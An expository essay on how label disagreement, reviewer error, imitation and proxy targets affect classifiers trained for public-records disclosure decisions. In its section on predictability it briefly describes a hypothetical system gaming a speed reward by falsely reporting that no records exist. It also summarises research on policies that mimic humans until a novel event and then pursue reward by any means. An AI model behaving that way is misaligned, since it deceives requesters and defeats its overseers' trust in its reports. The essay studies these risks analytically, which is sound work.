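People who label text for language research often answer questions that no rule settles, such as whether a comment is toxic. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that careful annotators can differ on such a question because the comment is ambiguous or because more than one answer is plausible. She calls this *human label variation* and distinguishes it from errors such as lapses of attention. She accepts that some questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird, have one right answer. She wants researchers to publish every annotator's label, and to train and test systems on the variation. A majority vote discards this variation, giving a comment that 51 per cent of annotators call toxic the same label as one that they all call toxic.

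There is good evidence that not all disagreement is error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people still disagree about whether one sentence follows from another even as researchers collect more ratings, so noise alone cannot explain the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that people disagree on more than 30 per cent of the examples in two datasets of human preferences, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases.

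At TREC, error by the first-pass reviewer or the senior lawyer explained about 95 per cent of the overturned labels. The difference probably comes mostly from the task. The TREC reviewers had written guidelines and someone with the authority to say what the request meant, whereas people who choose the better of two answers are partly reporting their own taste. Disclosure review involves both questions of fact, such as whether an email mentions fantasy football, and judgements on which careful officials may differ, such as whether someone's privacy outweighs the public's interest in a file.

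A single reviewer may also find both answers acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy* and show that ordinary yes-or-no labels conceal it. Applied to disclosure, suppose that a share u of reviewers think a passage must be withheld, a share v think that either answer is defensible, and the rest think it must be released. If a fraction f of the undecided reviewers withhold when they have to choose, then

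share who withhold = u + fv.

If half of the reviewers withhold the passage, they may be split between two firm views (u = 0.5, v = 0), or they may all find both answers defensible and pick at random (u = 0, v = 1, f = 0.5). More labels of the same kind will not distinguish these cases, because many combinations of u, v and f produce the same split. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, the underlying views can be recovered only if the form has an option for each view, such as a "Maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable. An archive that records only "withheld" or "released" has no such option.

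This affects which system looks best. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a model by its agreement with forced answers could mean picking one that performed up to 31 per cent worse than the model their own method selected. That figure is a worst case and rests on simulation. Nobody had asked the human raters which answers they would have accepted, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

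### How to tell a slip from an arguable case

An agency can have people re-read the documents on which its reviewers disagreed, with "arguable" as a permitted answer. Because Grossman and Cormack used that category so differently, at least two people should re-read each document independently and write down their reasons. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines a label as an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions. If the re-readers can justify both answers from the guidelines, the document is arguable. If one answer depends on ignoring or misreading the guidelines, that answer is an error, however many reviewers chose it.

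Having the same people label some documents twice helps to separate lapses from stable differences. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write annotator i's label for item j on occasion t as

Y = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true answer, β_j is the error due to the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ_ijt is a momentary lapse. Only the last term changes when the same person labels the same item again. Chew and colleagues also extend the model to tasks where different annotators can each have a valid answer, and propose a way to check which version fits the data better.

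People who label the same item twice often give different answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes annotators who rated 24 pairs of texts a second time after a delay. Depending on the question, they gave the same rating on a five-point scale for 16 to 19 of the pairs, and never moved by more than one point. Barnett and Godjevac cite a study of medical coding in which coders matched their own earlier codes 64 per cent of the time and each other's 47 per cent, so much of the disagreement between coders may have come from each coder's own inconsistency. A changed answer does not prove an error, though. All three of Grossman's reversals were on documents that Cormack had found arguable.

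Adding reviewers can also help distinguish errors from hard cases. If each reviewer independently makes a mistake on one document in ten, a large panel will split about 90 to 10 on a clear document. If the split stays near even as the panel grows, either the document is arguable or many of the reviewers are misreading it in the same way.

Reviewers' behaviour offers clues that take less effort to collect. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators took nearly a standard deviation longer on decisions that divided them than on unanimous ones. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two options, while those who agreed were more likely to have re-read the text. An agency could use such signs to choose which documents to re-read, but they are too weak to decide a case, since the correlation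 between time taken and disagreement in the first study was only 0.32.

A classifier's score can't replace re-reading the passages. The classifier learned a score of 0.6 for the passages naming foreign officials, which looks like divided opinion even though every passage had a right answer.

### The target in each situation

If a document has a right answer, that answer should be the target, even when reviewers decided otherwise. Combining several independent labels will remove many random errors, but not a misreading that reviewers share, as they probably did on the two technical requests at TREC. Someone who understands the request has to check a sample and have the affected documents relabelled.

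Some arguable cases can be made clear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tasks that are ambiguous, because information is missing, from tasks that are vague, because nobody has said where to draw the line. More context can resolve an ambiguity. For example, "shredding" is also slang for snowboarding, and the rest of that email exchange might show which meaning the sender intended. When a task is vague, someone has to decide how the guidelines apply. One arguable TREC email was about deleting redundant copies of credit approval lists, and the guidelines left unclear whether that counted as destroying documents. Once the senior lawyer decides that it does, later reviewers who mark such emails non-responsive are making an error.

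For cases that remain arguable, the system should predict which answers are defensible, or what share of informed reviewers would accept each. A tester should not mark it down for choosing one defensible answer when the label is a different defensible answer. In a simulated experiment, Guerdan and colleagues (2024) found that assuming a single right answer made systems look worse than they were.

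The agency still has to release or withhold each document. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) argue that whoever uses the system should decide how to resolve arguable cases. A content moderator, for example, might remove anything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading. A freedom-of-information office could adopt and publish a rule to release arguable passages or send them to a senior official. If the office instead trains a system to imitate past decisions, the system will resolve arguable cases whichever way the office's reviewers leaned when they had to choose.

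## The case for copying human decisions

A disclosure office that wants to train a system usually has one large set of examples, its own reviewers' past decisions. Having senior staff carefully relabel them would produce better examples, but it would be slow and expensive, so the office has to decide whether copying imperfect decisions is good enough. There are serious arguments that it is, including one from psychologists, who found that a simple model that copies an expert's judgments is often more accurate than the expert.

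### A model of the judge against the judge

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these profiles and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the diagnoses to fit the formulas, so each one modeled a psychologist's judgment rather than the illness.

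He then compared both with the diagnoses. The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's had one of 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the models still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons. Psychologists call this method *judgmental bootstrapping* (it is unrelated to statistical bootstrapping).

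Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they rate the same profile differently on different days. A formula gives the same profile the same score every time, while keeping the judge's policy, meaning the weight the judge usually gives to each piece of information.

An equation shows when this helps. Let R_e be the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores, and R_s the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own model. Let G be the correlation between those two formulas, and C the correlation between what each of them fails to capture. Then

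judge's correlation with the diagnoses = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²),

model's correlation with the diagnoses = G·R_e.

Replacing the judge with the model raises accuracy by removing the factor R_s, which is below 1. It also removes the second term, which is whatever the judge got right in ways that a weighted sum can't express. For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, which leaves the small net improvement he observed.

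Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average rating correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so modelling could remove little more, and it still lost the valid judgment that the model didn't capture. An office that already has several independent labels for each document should expect the same result.

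Later research found the effect in many fields, though it is usually small. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. On average, the models' correlation with the right answers was 0.07 higher than the judges'. The models did better on 35 tasks, worse on 11 and equally well on six. The average gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.10 for experts. A disclosure office with experienced reviewers therefore can't count on much improvement from bootstrapping. Economists have since built a "predicted judge" from New York bail decisions on the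 same principle, and AI researchers have found that a strong model can outperform the weaker one that supplied its labels.

A model of a person's judgments also reproduces that person's bad policy. The judgments of Goldberg's least accurate psychologist correlated 0.14 with the diagnoses, and the model of that psychologist correlated 0.16. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Goldberg proposed bootstrapping only for situations where nobody has reliable information about the outcomes. He also quoted an earlier warning that if judges share "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too.

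It is also doubtful how much of the improvement comes from the judge's policy. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports a test he ran with Bernard Corrigan on five data sets. They chose the size of each variable's weight at random but kept its direction, so better exam results still raised an applicant's predicted grades. They made 10,000 such formulas for each data set, and also tried giving every variable the same weight. The figures are correlations with the true values.

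| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
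| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fourth row comes from Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions. Its figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee rests on only 23 students, but the other rows show a similar pattern. Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better every time. The judges had chosen the variables and the direction of each, and almost any formula that applied these consistently would have beaten them. Dawes and Corrigan's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

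An office might therefore get most of the benefit by writing down what its reviewers should look for and applying those criteria uniformly, without fitting anything to their decisions. This works best when a few numbers describe each case and everyone knows which decision a higher value of each number supports. Copying probably contributes more for documents than it did in these studies, because nobody can list in advance every wording that identifies an informant, and past decisions contain many examples. But a large classifier may also copy more of the reviewers' habits, because it can fit patterns that a sum of 11 scores cannot.

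### Errors that averaging removes

Bootstrapping reduces *random error*, mistakes that vary from one occasion or reviewer to the next and tend to cancel when averaged, but it doesn't reduce systematic error. Suppose an office has 1,000 passages containing home addresses, which are exempt, and 1,000 containing the names of officials the government has already publicly identified, which are not exempt. Hurried reviewers overlook one address in five. They also habitually black out names, and release only one in ten of those already made public.

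| | Home addresses | Published names |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | Withhold | Release |
| One reviewer is wrong | 20% | 90% |
| A majority of five independent reviewers is wrong | 6% | 99% |
| A classifier trained on the decisions is wrong | 0% | 100% |

The classifier learns that reviewers withhold 80 per cent of the addresses and 90 per cent of the names. If the office withholds everything that scores above 0.5, it will withhold all 2,000 passages. The classifier then makes 1,000 mistakes, compared with the reviewers' 1,100, so it is more accurate than they are. However, it also withholds the 100 published names that the reviewers released.

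Random errors cancel out here because most reviewers get the addresses right and the office uses a threshold of one half. A cautious office would choose a lower threshold, such as the 0.1 in the earlier example. Suppose reviewers accidentally withhold 15 per cent of a large group of harmless passages. The classifier gives every passage in the group a score of 0.15, which is above 0.1, so the office withholds all of them.

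### Learning from noisy labels

The office could avoid that result if it knew how often its reviewers made each kind of mistake. In the notation used earlier, with c for the chance that a passage is exempt and a and b for the rates of wrong withholding and wrong release, the chance that a reviewer withholds it is

r = a + (1 − a − b)c.

If a and b are the same for every passage and add up to less than 1, r rises whenever c rises. The classifier therefore ranks passages in the right order, even though its scores are wrong, and the office only has to move the threshold. If reviewers wrongly withhold 10 per cent of non-exempt passages and wrongly release 30 per cent of exempt ones, then r = 0.1 + 0.6c, and a passage that is more likely exempt than not will score above 0.4. The cautious office, which wants to withhold when c is at least 0.1, needs a threshold of 0.16.

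In 2013 the computer scientist Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues turned this into a general method for training on faulty labels. They assumed that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, that the two error rates add up to less than 1, and that the developer knows the rates or can estimate them. One of their methods changes the loss function. Write L(q, 1) and L(q, 0) for the ordinary penalties on a prediction q when the label is 1 or 0. When the recorded label is 1, the developer uses

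[(1 − a)L(q, 1) − bL(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b),

and when it is 0,

[(1 − b)L(q, 0) − aL(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

An exempt passage gets the label 1 with probability 1 − b and the label 0 with probability b. The average of the two corrected penalties, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly L(q, 1), the penalty for a correct label. The same holds for non-exempt passages. With enough examples, training on the faulty labels therefore approaches the result of training on correct ones.

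This is the strongest mathematical defence of training on imperfect decisions, but it depends on the error rates being the same from case to case. In the example with addresses and names, they vary. Reviewers wrongly withhold 90 per cent of the published names but might wrongly withhold hardly anything else. The names, none of which are exempt, score 0.9, and the addresses, all of which are exempt, score 0.8. Any threshold low enough to withhold the addresses therefore also withholds the names, and no single pair of error rates can correct the loss for both.

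In practice, reviewers' errors depend on the case, as the labels on the two technical requests at TREC showed. An office could estimate a separate error rate for each kind of document, but it would need to know which kinds its reviewers get wrong and have trustworthy answers for a sample of each.

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reviewers' error rates when no trustworthy answers are available. Several reviewers label the same documents. The procedure starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each reviewer's error rates against them. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

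It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing the answers, but the agreement rates do contain the information if the reviewers err independently. Take three reviewers who are equally likely to err in either direction, with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. The rate at which the first two agree, A₁₂, satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1),

and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Suppose the first and second reviewers agree on 74 per cent of documents, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the first reviewer is 90 per cent accurate. The others come out at 80 and 70 per cent. (The same agreement rates would also fit reviewers who were right only 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, so one has to assume that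 reviewers are mostly better than chance.)

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each document has one right answer, that a reviewer's error rates depend only on that answer, and that reviewers err independently once the answer is fixed. Habits shared by reviewers violate the last two assumptions. If four out of five reviewers black out every published name, the method will classify the names as exempt and assign a high error rate to the fifth reviewer, who released them. The more consistently the four agree, the more weight the method gives their answers. It is useful for finding a careless reviewer among careful ones, but it can't detect a mistake that most of the office makes.

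### Treating like cases alike

Reducing random variation also makes decisions fairer. If two people request the same kind of record and get different answers because one official was tired, the office has treated one of them unfairly, whichever answer was right. Reviewers do vary in this way, like the medical coders who often contradicted their own earlier codes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes consistency as the main thing a model adds to an expert's rules, and cites three studies in which companies made better production decisions with such models.

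A consistent rule is also easier to examine, as the inquiry into St George's showed. But any fixed rule is consistent, including Dawes and Corrigan's random weights, so a rule that comes from the statute or the manual is just as consistent as one that comes from past decisions. Consistency supports copying only where nobody can write an adequate rule, or where the public has come to rely on past practice and a sudden change would be unfair.

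Consistency also makes a bad policy harder to escape. St George's program penalised every applicant with a non-European name, whereas a panel of individuals would presumably have included someone who didn't. In the example above, the reviewers release 100 of the 1,000 published names by departing from their habit. A requester who sees a name in one file and a black bar over it in another can show the inconsistency to an appeal body. A classifier that blacks out the name everywhere removes that evidence.

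A classifier can distinguish cases only by the information it receives. Two passages with the same wording get the same score, even if one names an official whose appointment is public and the other names one whose appointment is secret. The cases are legally different, and a reviewer who checked the appointments would treat them differently.

### When the law gives the decision to an official

The arguments so far assume that reviewers can be wrong. A bolder argument is that they cannot be, at least when the law entrusts the decision to a particular official. For example, American government information becomes classified when an official with the necessary authority determines that its release could damage national security. On this view, the determination is what makes the information classified, so there is no separate fact for the official to get wrong. The error rates a and b are therefore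 zero by definition, and a system that always predicts the official's decision is always right.

The case for copying human decisions is partly right. An American agency may choose to release certain exempt records, and where the law leaves that choice open, neither decision is a legal error. Someone also has to settle arguable cases, as the senior lawyers did at TREC, and when the guidelines leave a question open, there may be no better authority than the people who do this.

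However, disclosure law lets other people overrule the official. In the United States, a requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The court considers the matter afresh, and the agency must justify withholding the record. An interagency panel hears appeals when American agencies refuse to declassify records. In Britain, the Information Commissioner can order a public body to release a record, and either side can take the dispute to a tribunal. In a lawsuit, the judge can reject a party's claim that a document is privileged. These bodies check whether the official applied the standard properly, and every appeal would fail if the official's decision were itself the standard.

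American law once reflected something close to the bolder view. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), a case about records on an underground nuclear test, the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not allow judges to review whether a record had been properly classified. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto. The exemption now covers only records that are "in fact properly classified", and a judge may read them in private to check. Judges still defer heavily to agencies on national security, but they do so because they think the agency is better placed to judge the danger, which assumes that its judgment can be right or wrong.

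The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a decision can be final without being infallible. A scorer's ruling may be final, so the players must accept it, but the scorer still has a scoring rule to apply and can apply it badly. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, it would be a different game. Hart's distinction answers defenders of copying human decisions who might say that the correct decision is whatever the final court would decide. A judge deciding whether a passage is exempt also has a rule to apply, and predicting her own ruling would not help her reach it.

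Even if one accepts this fallback position, it does not justify training on an office's archive. Junior staff or contractors made most of the decisions there, and nobody appealed them. The successful appeals at TREC show that the first decision can differ from the authoritative one. A system built to reproduce authoritative decisions would need examples of them.

The argument from authority works better as an argument about who should sign the decision than as one for copying human decisions. If the law names an official because that person must answer for the result, a program does not gain the official's authority by deciding as the official would. It can make recommendations, but they can be wrong in the same ways as a junior colleague's.

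### Predictability

A system that maximises a score can find strategies that nobody intended. If an office rewarded a system for closing requests quickly, it might learn to report that no records exist. A system that does only what a reviewer would do should never surprise the office in this way. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, gives this as the main advantage of a "copycat" system, which "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano is writing about systems much more powerful than document classifiers, which might otherwise scheme against their users. But Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that systems that learn from human labels already imitate people, so the argument applies to them too.

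Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) formalize the idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator starts with a list of policies the human might be following and a prior weight for each. Every time it sees the human decide, it raises the weight of the policies that predicted the decision well. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy with substantial weight gives that action. It asks the human with the remaining probability.

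Suppose three policies remain plausible, and they assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the reviewer withholding a passage, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to the reviewer releasing it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, so it withholds with probability 0.6 and releases with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the reviewer. If any plausible policy assigns zero probability to release, the imitator will not release the passage on its own.

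Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often as it learns. They also prove that an event that would have been very unlikely with the human making every decision remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The event's probability has an upper limit, which falls towards zero as the event becomes rarer under the human. In a simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three demanding clients. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times, about 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client left.

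The guarantee requires that the human's true policy be on the imitator's list, and that the developer set the cut-off for "substantial weight" well below that policy's prior weight, which nobody knows. The three researchers acknowledge that the first condition is unrealistic in many settings. The theorem's bound on how often the imitator asks is also enormous. With two possible actions, a prior weight of one in a thousand for the true policy and a cut-off of one in a hundred thousand, the imitator could ask about each of the first 48 billion billion decisions without exceeding it. The simulation did far better than the bound, so the practical case rests more on experiments than on the theorem.

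Imitating people is also different from starting with an imitation and training it further. Developers often train a language model to predict human text, then train it to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why the penalty may not keep the model acting like a human. A policy could behave exactly like the human until some new kind of event occurs, then pursue the reward by any means. Data from before the event can't distinguish this policy from the human's, so an ideal learner has to give it some probability, and more if it is simple to describe. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, its share is about one in a million. Even so, a system under further training can adopt the policy for a total penalty of only about 20 bits, however long it continues.

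This is a theoretical result about an ideal learner. The researchers also trained a real language model in this way and found behaviour that they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help as the starting point. Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, are considerably more optimistic about imitation with no reward added. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they reject six arguments that an advanced imitator would pose a risk of human extinction. They may well be right, but an office needs much more than that from a review system, which could be safe in their sense and still black out every published name.

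Christiano's own objection in the Arbital essay is that a machine usually can't copy a person exactly, and the best available copy may be much worse than the original. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. The person never stacks them that slowly, so a robot that does so never matches the person. A robot that knocks the blocks over every time matches the person in 5 per cent of trials. By several standard measures of similarity, the robot that always fails is the better mimic, although anyone would prefer the slow one.

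Copying human decisions can cause harm when reviewers have information that the system lacks. Christiano regards missing information as a lesser problem, because the system can still predict the human's choice from whatever it does see. But the choice that best predicts the reviewers' decisions may not be the best one to act on. Suppose reviewers look up each of 1,000 names in a staff directory that the system cannot consult. They release the 600 names they find and withhold the other 400. If the passages otherwise look alike, the system gets the most matches by releasing all 1,000. It then agrees with the reviewers on 60 per cent of the names, but exposes 400 people whose names the reviewers withheld. Withholding all 1,000 names would expose nobody, but the agreement rate would be only 40 per cent.

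## Labels that answer a different question

An accurate label can still mislead a system if it answers a question other than the one the decision depends on. A *proxy* is something measurable used in place of what one wants to know. Developers rely on proxies because what they want to know is often hard to measure, while something close to it is already in a database. The database may hold a fact when the decision depends on a rule, a sum of money when it depends on a need, or an expert's grade when it depends on how a patient is doing.

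Medical researchers sometimes use one term for both proxies and mistakes. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) counts both human error and inadequate proxies as "labeling bias". *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses "label bias" only for a biased proxy that replaces the ideal target. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. If one of five independent reviewers makes a mistake, the other four can outvote it. But if all five correctly look up what a patient's treatment cost, averaging their answers gives the cost and still doesn't show how ill the patient is.

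A proxy does harm when it differs between two cases that are alike in what matters. If it always rises and falls with the thing it replaces, it does little harm, because the system will still rank cases in the right order.

### Whether a feature is present and whether a rule is broken

If a school bans short skirts, "is this skirt short?" and "does this skirt break the rule?" ought to get the same answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Judging facts, judging norms*. The researchers wrote four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, any one of which broke it. The pet code, for instance, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people judged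 every item in each version of the task.

One group answered only the factual questions, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone said yes to any of the three features. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Nobody did both versions for the same rule.

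The factual answers produced more violations under all four rules. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among the meals whose features people disagreed about most, the figure was 63 per cent.

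Part of this could be arithmetic, since someone who wrongly says yes 5 per cent of the time to each of three unrelated questions will create a violation for 14 per cent of harmless items. But in 11 cases out of 12, the people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the individual features, so adding up three answers can't be the whole explanation. A lack of context doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers told another group what the judgement was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and its answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations.

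Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong accusation may hurt someone, while a wrong description of a photograph doesn't. A person who thinks a dog is probably large, but isn't sure, can say that it is large and also say that it doesn't break a rule against large dogs. These answers don't contradict each other, because the second also depends on which mistake she thinks is worse.

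The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the rule judgements as the reference standard. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate and flagged too many items as violations. Switching to factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, using a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, whereas keeping the small model and training it on rule judgements improved it by about 5.5 per cent. That comparison is rough because the comment classifiers varied a lot between training runs. A developer who tried to compensate by raising the threshold for a violation would still need some rule judgements to know how far to raise it, because the gap differed from rule to rule.

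"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the people who answered the rule question. The experiment shows that the two questions are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the more lenient answers were right. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first. Their participants were American and Canadian crowd workers, not trained reviewers. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a collection with more clear cases would probably show smaller differences.

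There seems to be no published replication. A related study, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), asked language models whether someone had broken a rule and found that their answers depended on the rule's purpose as well as its wording. Changing the prompt and the answer scale shifted the answers but did not remove this pattern. So a model asked directly whether someone broke a rule may do more than check for features, although the study did not compare the two ways of asking.

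These results partly support training a disclosure office's model on the office's past decisions to withhold or release. Those decisions are rule judgements, made by officials who knew they would have consequences. Replacing them with cheap factual labels in the hope of being more objective could give the model a worse target. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend a third option, in which developers collect new rule judgements under conditions designed to limit known biases. They accept that this costs much more.

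### Medical costs in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme. It referred those in the top 45 per cent to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

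The program's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and did not include race. Its target was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White ones. At the score where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the program had been trained to predict costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

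This happens because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely causes, including transport, work and child care, mistrust of doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients who can easily see a doctor, and $1,500 for patients who can't. A patient with three conditions in the first group and a patient with four in the second would then both have a predicted cost of $6,000. Better data or a more powerful model would not rank the sicker patient higher, because both predictions are already correct.

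Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
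| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, and none was bad at finding the rest. The choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, though a developer who looked only at overall performance might have thought the choice hardly mattered.

The study's best-known figure is larger and comes from a different exercise. Using the commercial program's scores, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase shows how unequal the scores were, but it does not predict what retraining would achieve, because the swaps used patients' recorded illnesses, which no model would have in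 advance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the target, from cost to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The doctors who made the enrolment decisions corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those among them with the worst predicted health. A new system trained on the doctors' decisions would therefore probably have had most of the same problem.

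The manufacturer's original choice of cost as the target was defensible, because the programme exists partly to save money and cost was the usual target across the industry, including among non-profit hospitals and academics. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A doctor can only diagnose patients who come in, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses partly reflect clinicians' judgement and available resources. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the count understates their needs and the true gap is larger than the measured one. Laboratory results, which are less affected by this problem, showed a gap in the same direction. The hospital ultimately wants to know who would benefit from the programme. Neither target measures this directly, and enrolment may itself change the outcome.

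Later work has supported the main finding. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fitted two models that differed only in whether they were trained to predict cost or number of conditions. Training on the number of conditions reduced the gap by 0.47 conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58), in a population that averaged 1.35 conditions per patient. That model had an advantage because the number of conditions was both its target and the reference standard. The target was also the reference standard in the last row of the table above and for St George's program.

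*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) turned the finding into a test, AEquity, which measures how easily a model learns each possible target for each group of patients. With a sample of 1,024 patients (about 3 per cent of the available data), half of them Black and half White, it could identify the least biased of the three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. A developer could therefore compare several targets on a small sample before paying to label a large one, but the test helps only if a reasonable target is among those already recorded.

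### Radiologists' grades in place of pain

Osteoarthritis wears away the joints, and doctors commonly judge its severity in the knee by grading an X-ray from 0 to 4. Black Americans report more knee pain than White Americans whose X-rays have the same grade. Many researchers took this to mean that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Obermeyer, tested whether the grade instead failed to capture something in the knee. Researchers had developed the grading system decades earlier in white British populations.

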